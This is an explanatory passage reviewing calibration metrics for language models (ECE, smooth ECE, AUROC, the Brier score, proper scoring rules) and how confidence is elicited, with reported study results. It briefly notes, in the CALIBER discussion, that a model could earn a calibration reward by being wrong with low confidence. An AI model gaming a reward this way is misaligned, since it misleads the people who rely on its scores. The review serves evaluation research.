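The same example shows why a finite test cannot measure exact ECE when every answer has a different confidence. We cannot tell from the results whether right and wrong answers are mixed at random or sorted by tiny differences in confidence. *How Flawed Is ECE?* (Chidambaram, Lee and colleagues, 2024) has since identified exactly where the jumps occur and proposed a continuous alternative.

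Błasiok and colleagues start from a different question: how much would the confidences have to change for the model to be perfectly calibrated? The *distance from calibration* is the smallest average change that would do it:

distance from calibration = min E[ |confidence − g| ], over all perfectly calibrated g

Here g is an alternative set of confidences for the same answers. In the example, the distance is at most 0.001 because moving every confidence back to 0.5 makes the model calibrated. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (2025) explains that this measure cannot change abruptly, since changing the confidences by an average of ε changes the distance by at most ε.

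The distance depends on the confidences, the outcomes and which changes the questions themselves allow. *Computational and Statistical Hardness of Calibration Distance* (2026) proves that finding it exactly is NP-hard in general, meaning that no efficient method is known and most computer scientists expect none, so researchers use approximations. For those who want to keep using bins, Błasiok and colleagues recommend shifting all the edges by a random amount and adding the average bin width to the ECE. The total is an upper bound on the distance, but with ten bins the width alone adds 0.10.

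*Smooth ECE* (Błasiok and Nakkiran, 2024) replaces the bins with a moving average. The method subtracts each answer's confidence from its outcome, 1 if correct and 0 if not. At each point on the confidence scale, it averages these differences, giving the most weight to nearby answers, and then it averages the absolute values of the results over the whole scale. Because the weights fall gradually with distance, a small change in confidence doesn't shift the estimate abruptly, as it can at a bin edge.

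Smooth ECE depends on the width of the moving average, and a wider one never gives a larger error. Błasiok and Nakkiran choose the width that equals the resulting error. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) notes that a computer can find this width quickly by repeatedly halving the range of possible widths, so the researcher doesn't have to set it. In one of Błasiok and Nakkiran's illustrations, ECE with 15 bins was 0.161 and smooth ECE was 0.138 ± 0.016, with the margin from a bootstrap. Smoothing removes the jumps but not the chance error, so a perfectly calibrated model has a smooth ECE of zero only with unlimited data.

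*A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) calls a calibration measure *testable* if a finite sample can reliably show whether a model's calibration error is below a chosen limit, and *actionable* if a small error guarantees something useful to people who use the model to make decisions. According to *Smoothed Elicitation Complexity for Approximate Γ-calibration of Discrete Classification Tasks* (2026), ECE is not testable, while distance from calibration is testable but not actionable.

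A small distance from calibration may not help a user, as the 1,000 answers at 0.52 and 0.58 show. Changing every confidence to 0.55 would make the model calibrated, so the distance is at most 0.03. But none of the answers at 0.52 are right, although a user who relies on them would expect about half to be.

*Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?* (2025) proposes Cutoff Calibration Error, which is meant to meet both standards. For each range of confidence, it takes the difference between the actual number of correct answers and the number the confidences imply, then divides by the total number of answers in the test. The error is the largest of these values. In the example, the confidences of the 450 answers at 0.52 imply 234 correct answers, but none are correct, which gives an error of 0.234.

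| Measure | Result for the same 1,000 answers |
|---|---|
| ECE, ten equal-width bins | 0.003 |
| Exact ECE | 0.465 |
| Distance from calibration | at most 0.03 |
| Smooth ECE | about 0.10 |
| Cutoff Calibration Error | 0.234 |

The guarantees for Cutoff Calibration Error are still loose. The margin of error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n for n answers, but with 20,000 answers and a conventional 5% risk of failure, the proven margin is about 0.16. The actual error is probably much smaller, since the proof has to cover the worst case. The 2026 ranking paper proposes another testable measure, rankECE, and suggests using it as a safeguard. A developer would test a trained model on new data and, if the error is too large, replace it with one that gives the same confidence every time.

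### What a report needs to state

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense observe that researchers rarely justify their choice of bins. They also checked the published reports for nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration results in any of them. Readers can interpret an ECE only if the report gives:

- **The number of answers**, in total and preferably in each bin. Without it, readers cannot tell how much of the error is due to chance. OpenAI's calibration plot for GPT-4 omits it.
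- **The questions and the source of the confidence**, such as token probabilities or a percentage the model wrote.
- **The exact formula**, including whether it covers only the chosen answers or every option, and whether it uses absolute or squared gaps.
- **The bins**: their number, whether they have equal widths or equal counts, and how the software treats tied confidences. Results for several numbers of bins show whether the conclusion depends on the choice.
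- **The uncertainty**: an interval, any correction for bias, and the average ECE that a perfectly calibrated model with the same confidences would get on the same test. An ECE of 0.09 means little if that average is 0.08.
- **For a comparison of two models**, results on the same questions and an interval for the difference in ECE. Each resample should draw the same questions for both models, so that questions that are hard for both do not add to the uncertainty about the difference.

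## What a low error does not guarantee

A source can have an ECE of zero even if its confidence doesn't help anyone tell its right answers from its wrong ones. Suppose two sources each answer 200 questions and get 140 (70%) right.

- **Source A** gives a confidence of 0.70 to every answer.
- **Source B** gives 0.85 to 100 answers, of which 95 are right, and 0.55 to the other 100, of which 45 are right.

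A is perfectly calibrated, so its ECE is 0. B is underconfident by 0.10 on the first group and overconfident by 0.10 on the second, so its ECE is 0.10. But B is more useful to someone who has time to check 100 answers, because checking the ones B gave with 0.55 confidence finds 55 of its 60 mistakes. Checking 100 of A's answers at random would find about 30 of its 60.

### Discrimination

B has better *discrimination*: its confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, whatever the numbers used. The usual measure is AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". Pick one right answer and one wrong answer at random. AUROC is the probability that the right one has the higher confidence, with a tie counted as half:

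AUROC = P(c_right > c_wrong) + ½ · P(c_right = c_wrong)

An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than a coin flip, and 1 means that every right answer has a higher confidence than every wrong one. All of A's pairs are ties, so its AUROC is 0.50. B has 140 × 60 = 8,400 pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence in 5,225 of them, the wrong answer has the higher confidence in 225, and 2,950 are ties. Each tie counts as half, so B's AUROC is (5,225 + 1,475) / 8,400, or about 0.80.

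AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences, so any rescaling that keeps the order leaves it unchanged, as *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) points out. Confidence can therefore be well calibrated without discriminating between correct and incorrect answers, or discriminate well despite poor calibration. The second case is fairly common in practice. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) tested several families of language models and found strong discrimination together with high ECE. In *How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?* (2026), the best-calibrated methods were not necessarily the best at identifying correct answers.

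A model that declines to answer when unsure will withhold many right answers if its confidence discriminates poorly between right and wrong ones. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, collected published AUROC values for factual questions and found that most lay between 0.70 and 0.85. They simulated a well-calibrated model with an error rate of 25% and an AUROC of 0.71. To reduce the error rate among the answers it gives to 5%, the model would have to withhold 52% of its right answers. At an AUROC of 0.85 it would still withhold about 28%, and the share falls below 5% only at 0.95 or higher.

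B faces the same trade-off. If it withholds every answer with a confidence of 0.55, its error rate falls from 30% to 5%, but it loses 45 of its 140 right answers (32%). No confidence threshold can lower A's error rate.

### The Brier score and its parts

The Brier score, from the 1950 paper on weather forecasts, responds to both calibration and discrimination. It is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

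Brier score = (1/N) · Σ (confidence − outcome)²

A lower Brier score is better. Each of A's right answers contributes 0.30² = 0.09 and each wrong one 0.70² = 0.49, so its score is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. The same calculation gives 0.1575 for B. The Brier score therefore ranks B ahead of A, the reverse of the ECE ranking.

In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy showed that the score splits into three parts:

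Brier score = uncertainty − resolution + reliability

- Uncertainty = ā(1 − ā), where ā is the overall accuracy.
- Resolution = Σ (n_k / N) · (a_k − ā)², where a_k is the accuracy of the n_k answers given at confidence level k.
- Reliability = Σ (n_k / N) · (a_k − c_k)², where c_k is the confidence at that level.

Uncertainty is the score a source gets by giving every answer a confidence equal to its overall accuracy, as A does. Resolution measures how far the accuracy at each confidence level is from the overall accuracy, and higher resolution lowers the score. Reliability, despite its name, measures miscalibration, and it equals the square of the root-mean-square calibration error when each confidence level has its own bin.

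For B, uncertainty is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. The two accuracies, 0.95 and 0.45, are each 0.25 from the overall 0.70, so resolution is 0.25² = 0.0625. Both confidences are off by 0.10, so reliability is 0.10² = 0.01. The total is 0.21 − 0.0625 + 0.01 = 0.1575, as before. A has the same uncertainty but zero for the other two parts. Miscalibration adds 0.01 to B's total, while resolution subtracts more than six times as much.

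Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*, derives the same parts by comparing forecasts. Replacing B's confidences with the observed accuracies, 0.95 and 0.45, lowers its score to 0.1475. The decrease of 0.01 is the reliability term. The corrected score is 0.0625 lower than A's 0.21, and that difference is the resolution. Siegert also warns that the three parts may not add up exactly when a bin contains answers with different confidences.

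The Brier score also has a weakness when a model judges its own answers. Uncertainty then depends on the model's accuracy, whereas in weather forecasting it depends on the weather and is the same for everyone who forecasts the same days. A model that gets 90% of its answers right and gives every answer a confidence of 0.90 has a Brier score of 0.09, better than B's, even though its confidence does not distinguish right answers from wrong ones. A model that gave only wrong answers, all at zero confidence, would have a perfect score. *CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026), a method for training models to state their confidence, also rewards correct answers, because a model could otherwise earn a high calibration reward by being wrong with low confidence.

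### Proper scoring rules

A scoring rule assigns a number to a forecast once the outcome is known. It is *proper* if forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe, and *strictly proper* if every other report gives a worse expected score. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, consider this property essential for evaluating forecasts.

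The Brier score is strictly proper. If an answer has a probability q of being right and the source reports p, the expected score is:

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The last term does not depend on the report, and the squared term is zero only when p = q.

ECE does not have this property. Suppose B learns that its two groups of answers have probabilities of 0.95 and 0.45. With unlimited data, reporting those probabilities gives an ECE of zero, and so does reporting 0.70 for every answer. On a finite test, the constant report never has a higher ECE than the honest one, and it has a lower ECE whenever chance puts one group's accuracy above its true probability and the other's below. With 200 questions, chance alone produces an average ECE of about 0.028 for the honest report and about 0.022 for the constant one.

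Replacing all of a source's confidences with their average never increases its ECE, whatever the results of the test. ECE is always at least |mean confidence − accuracy|, and it equals that difference when every answer has the same confidence.

Hartline, Hu and Wu (2025), in *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure*, prove that the same holds for the other calibration measures then in use, including distance from calibration. Their example for exact ECE is more extreme. The true probabilities are spread evenly between 1/3 and 2/3, and an honest forecaster gives a slightly different number each time. Each forecast is then its own group, so the measured error is at least 1/3. If a forecaster always gives 0.5, however, the error shrinks towards zero as the test grows. *Truthfulness of Calibration Measures* (2024) found a similar gap for forecasts made one after another.

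Hartline and colleagues propose a measure without this flaw. It splits the confidence scale in two at a random point, adds up the differences between confidence and outcome on each side, squares the two sums and averages over all possible split points. Honest reports minimise its expected value. There are limits to how far this approach extends:

- *Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction* (2026) proves that no calibration measure can be perfectly truthful when forecasts come one after another, if it must also tell calibrated forecasters from miscalibrated ones. Approximate truthfulness is possible.
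- *Truthful Calibration Errors for Multi-Class Prediction* (2025) shows that a truthful measure for yes-or-no forecasts stops being truthful when applied only to a model's reported confidence in a question with several options.

Even a truthful calibration measure gives A an error that approaches zero on a large test, because it measures only calibration. In practice, the risk of ECE being gamed comes more from developers than from models. A developer who chooses between versions of a model by ECE alone may pick the one that behaves like A.

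### Why recalibration adds little discrimination

Developers can often lower ECE without changing the model. The best-known method is temperature scaling, which Guo and colleagues tested on image and text classifiers. A model calculates a score z_i for each option and converts the scores into probabilities. Temperature scaling first divides every score by the same positive number T, the temperature:

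p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ exp(z_j / T)

Temperature scaling is equivalent to raising each original probability to the power 1/T and rescaling the results to sum to 1 (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026, *The Well-Tempered Classifier*). When T = 2, for example, this means taking square roots. Probabilities of 0.81, 0.09, 0.09 and 0.01 become 0.9, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.1, which sum to 1.6. Rescaling gives about 0.56, 0.19, 0.19 and 0.06. A temperature above 1 lowers the highest probability, and one below 1 raises it. The order of the options stays the same, so the model chooses the same answer and its accuracy does not change.

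The developer chooses T using questions left out of training, picking the value that gives the correct options the highest total log-probability. Choosing only one number carries little risk of fitting noise in the data. But Mattei and Loureiro note that if the model gets all of these questions right, the best temperature is zero, which makes the model completely certain of every answer.

Temperature scaling reduced the ECE of Guo and colleagues' 110-layer image classifier from 16.5% to 1.3%. A more flexible method with thousands of parameters overfitted the calibration data and raised the ECE to 25.5% instead.

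When every question has two options, temperature scaling also preserves the order of confidences across questions, so AUROC stays the same. With more options, the order can change. Suppose a model gives its chosen answer a probability of 0.62 on one question and splits the rest evenly among three other options. On another question, it gives its chosen answer 0.60 and puts the rest on one other option. At T = 2, these confidences become 0.42 and 0.55, which reverses their order. Such changes can raise or lower AUROC slightly, but using a single temperature for all questions adds no new information about which answers are wrong.

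In *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026) tested GPT-4.1 on a puzzle in which a person describes a piece and the model has to pick it out of 24. Over 554 placements, GPT-4.1 chose the right piece 53.4% of the time but assigned its choices an average probability of 0.97. To correct this overconfidence, the researchers fitted a temperature on separate data and got 16.5, which is extreme.

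| GPT-4.1, 554 placements | Mean confidence | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original probabilities | 0.973 | 0.442 | 0.644 | 0.439 |
| After temperature scaling | 0.531 | 0.157 | 0.623 | 0.271 |
| Constant 0.534, for comparison | 0.534 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.249 |

ECE fell by almost two thirds. AUROC dropped slightly, by an amount that could be due to chance. It changed at all because the model's interface returned only the 20 most probable tokens, so the number of pieces with a known probability varied from turn to turn.

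The last row shows what a source like A would score with GPT-4.1's accuracy; it is not from the experiment. Its Brier score is slightly lower than that of the rescaled probabilities, so the remaining miscalibration raised GPT-4.1's score at least as much as its modest discrimination lowered it. Removing overconfidence produced the large fall in the Brier score, from 0.439 to 0.271.

### Errors that cancel between subgroups

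A pooled ECE can also be low because a model is overconfident on one kind of question and underconfident on another. Suppose a model answers 100 history questions and 100 law questions, all with a confidence of 0.80. It gets 95 of the history questions and 65 of the law questions right. That is 160 out of 200, or 80%, so the pooled ECE is zero, even though the ECE within each subject is 0.15. A lawyer could not tell from the pooled figure that the model's 80% confidence is 15 points too high on law questions.

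A low ECE across all answers does not guarantee a low ECE within each subgroup, because overconfidence in one subgroup can cancel underconfidence in another when their answers share a bin. If the bins are the same, the pooled ECE is never higher than the average of the subgroup ECEs, weighted by size. Part of the difference between the two may be due to chance, since small groups inflate ECE.

AUROC can also mislead, because it can rise when confidence only distinguishes between subjects. If the model learned to give 0.95 to history answers and 0.65 to law answers, its ECE would be zero in both subjects and its pooled AUROC would rise from 0.50 to 0.73. But confidence would still be constant within each subject, with an AUROC of 0.50, so the lawyer would know how often the law answers are wrong but not which ones.

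The puzzle experiment had a similar result. Poelitz and colleagues also asked GPT-4.1, in a separate request, to state a probability for each piece. Over all 554 placements, these stated probabilities had an AUROC of 0.648 and an ECE of 0.152. On a subset of 228 mostly harder placements, of which the model got only 36% right, the AUROC was 0.5 and the ECE was 0.207.

Even details that should make no difference can define a subgroup. *Calibrated?* (2026) added patients' sexual orientation or religion to medical questions where these were not clinically essential. When the question described the patient as homosexual, AUROC fell by 3.2 points out of 100 for OpenBioLLM-70B, a medical language model. GPT-5.1's AUROC tended to rise with such additions. According to the paper, a model's probabilities can become less well calibrated even when its discrimination, which AUROC measures, holds steady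 or improves.

### Why ECE is still worth reporting

AUROC is still not a substitute for ECE. Under the earlier rule, if using a wrong answer costs someone $10 and checking an answer costs $1, they should check every answer with a confidence below 0.9. The table applies this rule to A, B and two relabelled versions of B.

| Source | Confidences | ECE | AUROC | Brier score | Average cost per answer |
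|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.210 | $1.00 |
| B | 0.85 and 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.158 | $1.00 |
| B, recalibrated | 0.95 and 0.45 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.148 | $0.75 |
| B, inflated | 0.99 and 0.98 | 0.285 | 0.80 | 0.289 | $3.00 |

All three versions of B have the same AUROC, but their costs range from $0.75 to $3.00. With the original numbers, the user checks everything, including 100 answers of which 95% are right, and B's better discrimination saves nothing. With the inflated numbers, the user checks nothing and pays for every mistake. Discrimination is enough when the user only needs to rank answers, for example to decide which 100 to check first. A user who applies a fixed threshold also needs the confidences to match how often the answers are right. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense likewise consider AUROC less useful for deployment, because a model can inflate all its confidences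 by the same amount and keep the same AUROC.

ECE is also easier to interpret than the Brier score because it is in units of probability, so an ECE of 0.10 means an average gap of 10 percentage points. A Brier score of 0.158 can't be read this way because it combines miscalibration, discrimination and the difficulty of the questions. ECE and the reliability diagram behind it directly address whether a model's "80%" means 80%.

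Researchers can calculate AUROC and the Brier score from the same data as ECE, and Finlay and colleagues report all three. If a paper also reports accuracy, readers can work out what a constant confidence would have scored. Results by subject or question type reveal errors that cancel out in the total.

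## Which confidence is being measured

Researchers can measure a language model's confidence by reading the probabilities it gives to possible answers, asking it to state a number, or inferring one from its behavior. The results can differ widely for the same answer, so an ECE applies to a model and the method used to measure its confidence, not to the model alone. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out that only the model's output probabilities exist before anyone asks for them, while researchers have to elicit or interpret the other signals.

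### Five signals from one question

Suppose a researcher asks a model for the capital of Australia and offers the options (A) Sydney, (B) Canberra, (C) Melbourne and (D) Perth. The model chooses Canberra. The researcher could measure its confidence in at least five ways, illustrated here with invented numbers.

Confidence can be measured as **the probability of the option letter**. Before writing each token (a word or part of a word), a language model assigns a probability to every token it could write next. The researcher ends the prompt where the answer should begin and reads the probabilities of the four letters. Say B gets 0.63, A 0.18, C 0.06 and D 0.03, and the other 0.10 goes to tokens such as "The". The researcher then *normalises* the letters' probabilities by dividing each by their sum, 0.90, so the confidence in B, Canberra, becomes 0.70. OpenAI's calibration plot for GPT-4 also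 uses token probabilities.

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, tested this signal on Anthropic models with up to 52 billion parameters. The largest were well calibrated on MMLU and several other tests, as long as the prompt listed the options. Without a list, the model divides its probability among different wordings of the same answer, such as "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president". Replacing the last option with "none of the above" worsened both accuracy and calibration, because even the largest model chose that option too rarely.

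A free-text answer may contain several tokens. Multiplying their probabilities penalises long answers, so researchers often take the geometric mean instead. If "Can" has a probability of 0.60 and "berra" 0.96, the product is 0.58 and the geometric mean is 0.76. Both numbers describe how likely the model is to write this text, which is not quite the same as how likely the answer is to be right.

Kadavath and colleagues also had models judge their own answers, a method they call P(True). The model first answers the question in its own words. It then receives a second prompt containing the question, "Canberra" as a proposed answer, and the options (A) true and (B) false. Its confidence is the probability it gives to A, such as 0.82. The method works for answers of any length, including computer programs, because the judgement is always a single letter. *What Large Language Models Know and What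 People Think They Know* used a version of it for short answers.

With no worked examples in the prompt, P(True) was poorly calibrated and usually close to 50%. With 20 examples it was reasonably well calibrated, though the examples improved AUROC less. Showing the model five of its own answers before asking about one of them also helped, at least when the answers were short. A model's own answers seem to be especially hard for it to judge, since it tends to rate them as plausible. Models of every size were better at judging answers written by smaller models.

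To measure **stated confidence**, the prompt asks for an answer and the probability that it is correct, and the model writes "Canberra, 95%". The model generates this number as text, like the rest of its reply, so the number need not match the 0.70 the model assigned to the letter B.

**Agreement among repeated answers** can also serve as the measure of confidence. The researcher asks the same question ten times, sampling each token according to the model's probabilities. If seven of the answers are Canberra, the confidence is 0.70. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024), which introduced the SimpleQA test of short factual questions, repeated each question 100 times. When the model writes only a letter, agreement approaches the letter's normalised probability as the number of repeats grows. When the model reasons first, agreement also reflects how often different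 lines of reasoning reach the same answer.

*Have LLMs Advanced Enough?* (2023) used agreement to measure GPT-4's calibration on JEEBench, a set of problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. It counted every answer option, not only the one GPT-4 chose, and found an average gap of 0.098 between confidence and accuracy. GPT-4 was slightly overconfident at high confidence and slightly underconfident elsewhere.

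A model can express confidence in hedging words, such as "It's probably Canberra" or "I'm not certain". Users see these phrases and may read more or less confidence into them than the model's record supports. To calculate an ECE from them, a researcher has to give each phrase a number. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) reports that when models say they do not know an answer, the numerical confidence they state is almost always near zero, so in those cases the number adds little to the words.

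### GPT-4's stated confidence on factual questions

*Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) compared these signals in five RLHF-trained assistants: GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Anthropic's Claude 1 and Claude 2, and Meta's Llama 2 70B Chat. The models gave free-text answers to 1,000 trivia questions from TriviaQA, 1,000 science exam questions from SciQ, and the 817 questions of TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions.

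Many of these models did not give outsiders access to token probabilities. The researchers therefore asked each question ten times and took the share of samples that gave the most common answer. The paper calls this the model's conditional probability, but it is agreement among samples, and it can only take values in steps of 0.1. These are the ECEs for GPT-4:

| Source of GPT-4's confidence | TriviaQA | SciQ | TruthfulQA |
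|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement among ten samples | 0.078 | 0.219 | 0.445 |
| Stated number, one guess | 0.024 | 0.201 | 0.350 |
| Stated number, best of four guesses | 0.041 | 0.056 | 0.198 |
| Phrase, converted using a survey of people | 0.051 | 0.148 | 0.241 |
| Phrase, converted using GPT-4's accuracy on other questions | 0.056 | 0.028 | 0.082 |

Every form of stated confidence had a lower ECE than agreement, but the size of the improvement depended on the prompt. When the prompt asked for one guess, stated confidence reduced the error by more than two thirds on TriviaQA and by less than a tenth on SciQ. The large improvement on SciQ came when the prompt asked for four guesses with a probability for each. Tian and colleagues borrowed this idea from the finding in psychology that thinking about alternatives makes people less overconfident. Part of the improvement in the last row comes from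 the conversion, which assigns each phrase the accuracy that GPT-4 achieved when it used that phrase on a separate set of questions.

Stated confidence kept its advantage over agreement after the researchers applied temperature scaling to both. On SciQ, the ECE was 0.084 for stated confidence with one guess and 0.165 for agreement. The researchers mention squared gaps when describing ECE, so these figures may not be comparable with those from papers that average absolute gaps, but comparisons within the table are still fair.

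The evidence on discrimination is weaker. Tian and colleagues report an "AUC" that differs from AUROC. They rank the answers by confidence, calculate the accuracy of the most confident 10%, 20% and so on, and find the area under the resulting curve. This area rises with the model's overall accuracy as well as with the quality of the ranking. On TriviaQA, GPT-4 scored 0.950 with agreement and 0.937 with one stated guess. The corresponding scores were 0.820 and 0.843 on SciQ, and 0.462 and 0.622 on TruthfulQA. Stated confidence had a clear advantage only on TruthfulQA.

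Not all the other models showed the same pattern as GPT-4. On SciQ, Claude 1's stated confidence with one guess had an ECE of 0.265, which was worse than the 0.216 for agreement, and the results for Llama 2 were mixed. For GPT-3.5 on TriviaQA, the ECE was 0.068 when the model gave its answer and confidence together, 0.131 when the researchers asked for the confidence in a second message, and 0.164 with a version of P(True) estimated from samples.

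### Medical exam questions and the opposite ranking

Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2025), in *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions*, reached what looks like the opposite conclusion. They gave nine models 2,522 multiple-choice questions from the US medical licensing examination. The prompt asked for a letter and a confidence from 0 to 100, and the researchers also recorded the probability of the letter, without normalising it. They then calculated how well each signal separated right answers from wrong ones:

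| Model | AUROC, stated confidence | AUROC, token probability |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.52 | 0.70 |
| GPT-4 | 0.61 | 0.82 |
| GPT-4o | 0.70 | 0.87 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.58 | 0.84 |
| Phi-3-Mini | 0.51 | 0.71 |

For all nine models, token probability separated correct answers from incorrect ones better than stated confidence did. The models usually stated a confidence above 80, in a multiple of five, whether or not they were right. With the best cutoff for token probability, 94% of GPT-4's answers above the cutoff were correct, compared with 57% of the rest. With the best cutoff for stated confidence, the figures were 84% and 70%. Steyvers and Peters describe the same tendency in earlier research.

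Token probability and stated confidence were closer on calibration. Bentegeac and colleagues measured adaptive calibration error, which sets the bins according to the data. The error was usually lower for token probability, but some of the larger models did better with stated confidence, and for GPT-4o both signals had an error below 10%.

### Why the studies disagree

Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of measure. Tian and colleagues based their main claim on ECE, and Bentegeac and colleagues based theirs on AUROC. GPT-4o answered 89% of the medical questions correctly, so a confidence of 90% on every answer would have given it an ECE of about 0.01 but an AUROC of only 0.50.

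*Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) found a similar pattern. The ECE was 0.036 for stated confidence, 0.037 for a signal read from the model's internal activity and 0.043 for one based on consensus in its behaviour. These differences could be due to chance, and the signals covered somewhat different sets of questions. Yet resolution, the part of the Brier score that reflects discrimination, was more than twice as high for the consensus signal as for stated confidence.

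The two studies also compared stated confidence with different measures. The medical study used token probabilities, while Tian and colleagues used agreement among ten samples. If an answer letter has a probability of 0.99 or 0.9999, ten samples will usually all agree in either case. GPT-4's best cutoff for token probability in the medical study was 100% after rounding, so much of the useful information lay in differences too small to measure with ten samples. The medical questions also came with answer options, whereas Tian and colleagues had to decide when different wordings counted as the same answer.

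Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, show how much the comparison can depend on the measurement alone. They tested five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on four sets of questions, giving 20 combinations. For each question, they held fixed the model's answer, its stated confidence and the judgment of whether the answer was right. They changed only the text that came before the answer when they measured its token probability.

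The token score averaged 0.149 when that text was just the question and 0.732 when it was the prompt that had originally produced the answer. The ranking of the answers also changed, raising the token score's AUROC from 0.568 to 0.757. Stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.702 throughout, so which signal was better on average depended on the prompt. By ECE, the better signal changed in 8 of the 20 combinations.

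Most of the shift came from the instruction. Asking for a short guess, without mentioning confidence, removed the average AUROC advantage of stated confidence. When the model saw options and answered with a letter, the effect on AUROC was much smaller, and the same signal was always better. The medical result is therefore less likely to be an artefact of the instruction than a result based on free text. Kim and Kang conclude that no prompt is neutral and recommend reading token probabilities under the prompt that will be used in practice.

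The gap between stated confidence and token probability can also depend on the language of the questions. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026) tested seven models on a version of MMLU in African languages. The ECE was 0.561 for stated confidence and 0.429 for token probability, while in English the two were about equal. The prompts for the two measures led to the same choice on only 73% of the questions in African languages, so comparing the measures can also mean comparing different answers.

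### Prompt wording and favoured numbers

Stated confidence depends on the prompt's instructions. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026), the prompt defines 0 as almost no chance of being correct, 70 as moderately confident and 100 as totally certain. A model following this prompt may write 70 to express moderate confidence, even if only half of such answers are correct. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) notes that the reliability of elicited confidence depends strongly on the prompt and on how researchers extract the number from the reply.

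A model's stated confidence can differ widely between tasks even when its accuracy is similar. In *Overconfidence is Key*, Groot and Valdenegro-Toro (2024) asked GPT-4 to classify 100 sentences as positive or negative and to solve 100 maths word problems, giving its confidence in each answer. It classified 92% of the sentences correctly with a mean confidence of 78.5%, so it was underconfident by 13.5 percentage points. It solved 93% of the maths problems with a mean confidence of 99.8%, so it was overconfident by 6.8 points.

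Newer models also mostly use a few numbers on the scale. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, asked six models to rate their confidence as a whole number from 0 to 100 on questions from MMLU, a maths test and TruthfulQA. Each model's three most frequent numbers made up 78% to 92% of its ratings.

| Model | Favourite number | Share of answers | Accuracy at that number | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
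| GPT-5.2 | 95 | 42% | 85% | 0.08 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100 | 68% | 79% | 0.15 |

A single confidence value that a model states often can account for most of its ECE. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave a confidence of 100 on 68% of answers and was overconfident by 21 points on them, which contributes roughly 0.14 to its ECE of 0.15. For GPT-5.2, the answers at 95 contribute about half of the total. An ECE for stated confidence may therefore reflect little of a model's calibration on the rest of the scale. Stated confidence can still be useful despite rounding, since GPT-5.2's had an AUROC of 0.88.

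Dai and Wang then changed the scale on which the models rated their confidence. On a scale from 0 to 20, every model's ratings separated right answers from wrong ones slightly better, relative to how well the model did the task. On a scale from 60 to 100, the ratings separated them less well because they were crowded near the top. When the scale ran from 0 to 73, 77% of GPT-5.2's ratings were still multiples of five. This suggests that the models' tendency to give certain numbers is partly separate from how confident they are.

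Stated confidence can fail more completely in small models. *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3-9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026) found that, with a minimal prompt, these models' stated confidence clustered at the top of the scale. The paper classifies such numbers as invalid measurements, not just poorly calibrated ones, but notes that a more detailed prompt might produce useful ones. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) reports that some replies contain no confidence value that software can read. Researchers who drop those replies calculate ECE only on the remaining questions, which may not be typical of the test.

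### Deciding whether a free-text answer is right

An ECE also depends on the rule for marking answers. With lettered options this is simple, but if the reference answer is "Canberra", a marker has to decide what to do with "It is Canberra" or "Canberra, ACT". *A Tale of Two Error Categories* (2026) describes several common rules:

- *Exact match* accepts only the reference text, ignoring capital letters, so it marks both of these answers wrong.
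- *Token F1* combines two proportions: the share of the answer's words that appear in the reference, and the share of the reference's words that appear in the answer. An answer passes if its score is above a threshold.
- *ROUGE-L* looks for the longest sequence of words that the two texts have in common, and *BLEU* also scores overlap in wording.
- An *LLM judge* is a language model that receives the question, the answer and the reference, and decides whether the answer is correct.

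Rules based on matching words can mark correct answers wrong and wrong answers correct. If the reference answer is "Canberra", the response "It is Canberra" has a token F1 of 0.50, while "Not Canberra" has 0.67 because it contains fewer extra words.

Marking errors change the ECE. Suppose a model gives every answer a confidence of 0.80 and 80% are right. If the marking rule rejects one in eight of the right answers, measured accuracy falls to 70% and the ECE rises from 0 to 0.10, although the answers and the confidence are unchanged. In Kim and Kang's experiments, exact match lowered measured accuracy by about 11 percentage points compared with a more lenient rule. The lower accuracy favoured whichever confidence signal gave lower numbers. When they read token probabilities after the bare question, exact match shifted the comparison with stated confidence in favour of token probability in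 all 15 combinations they checked.

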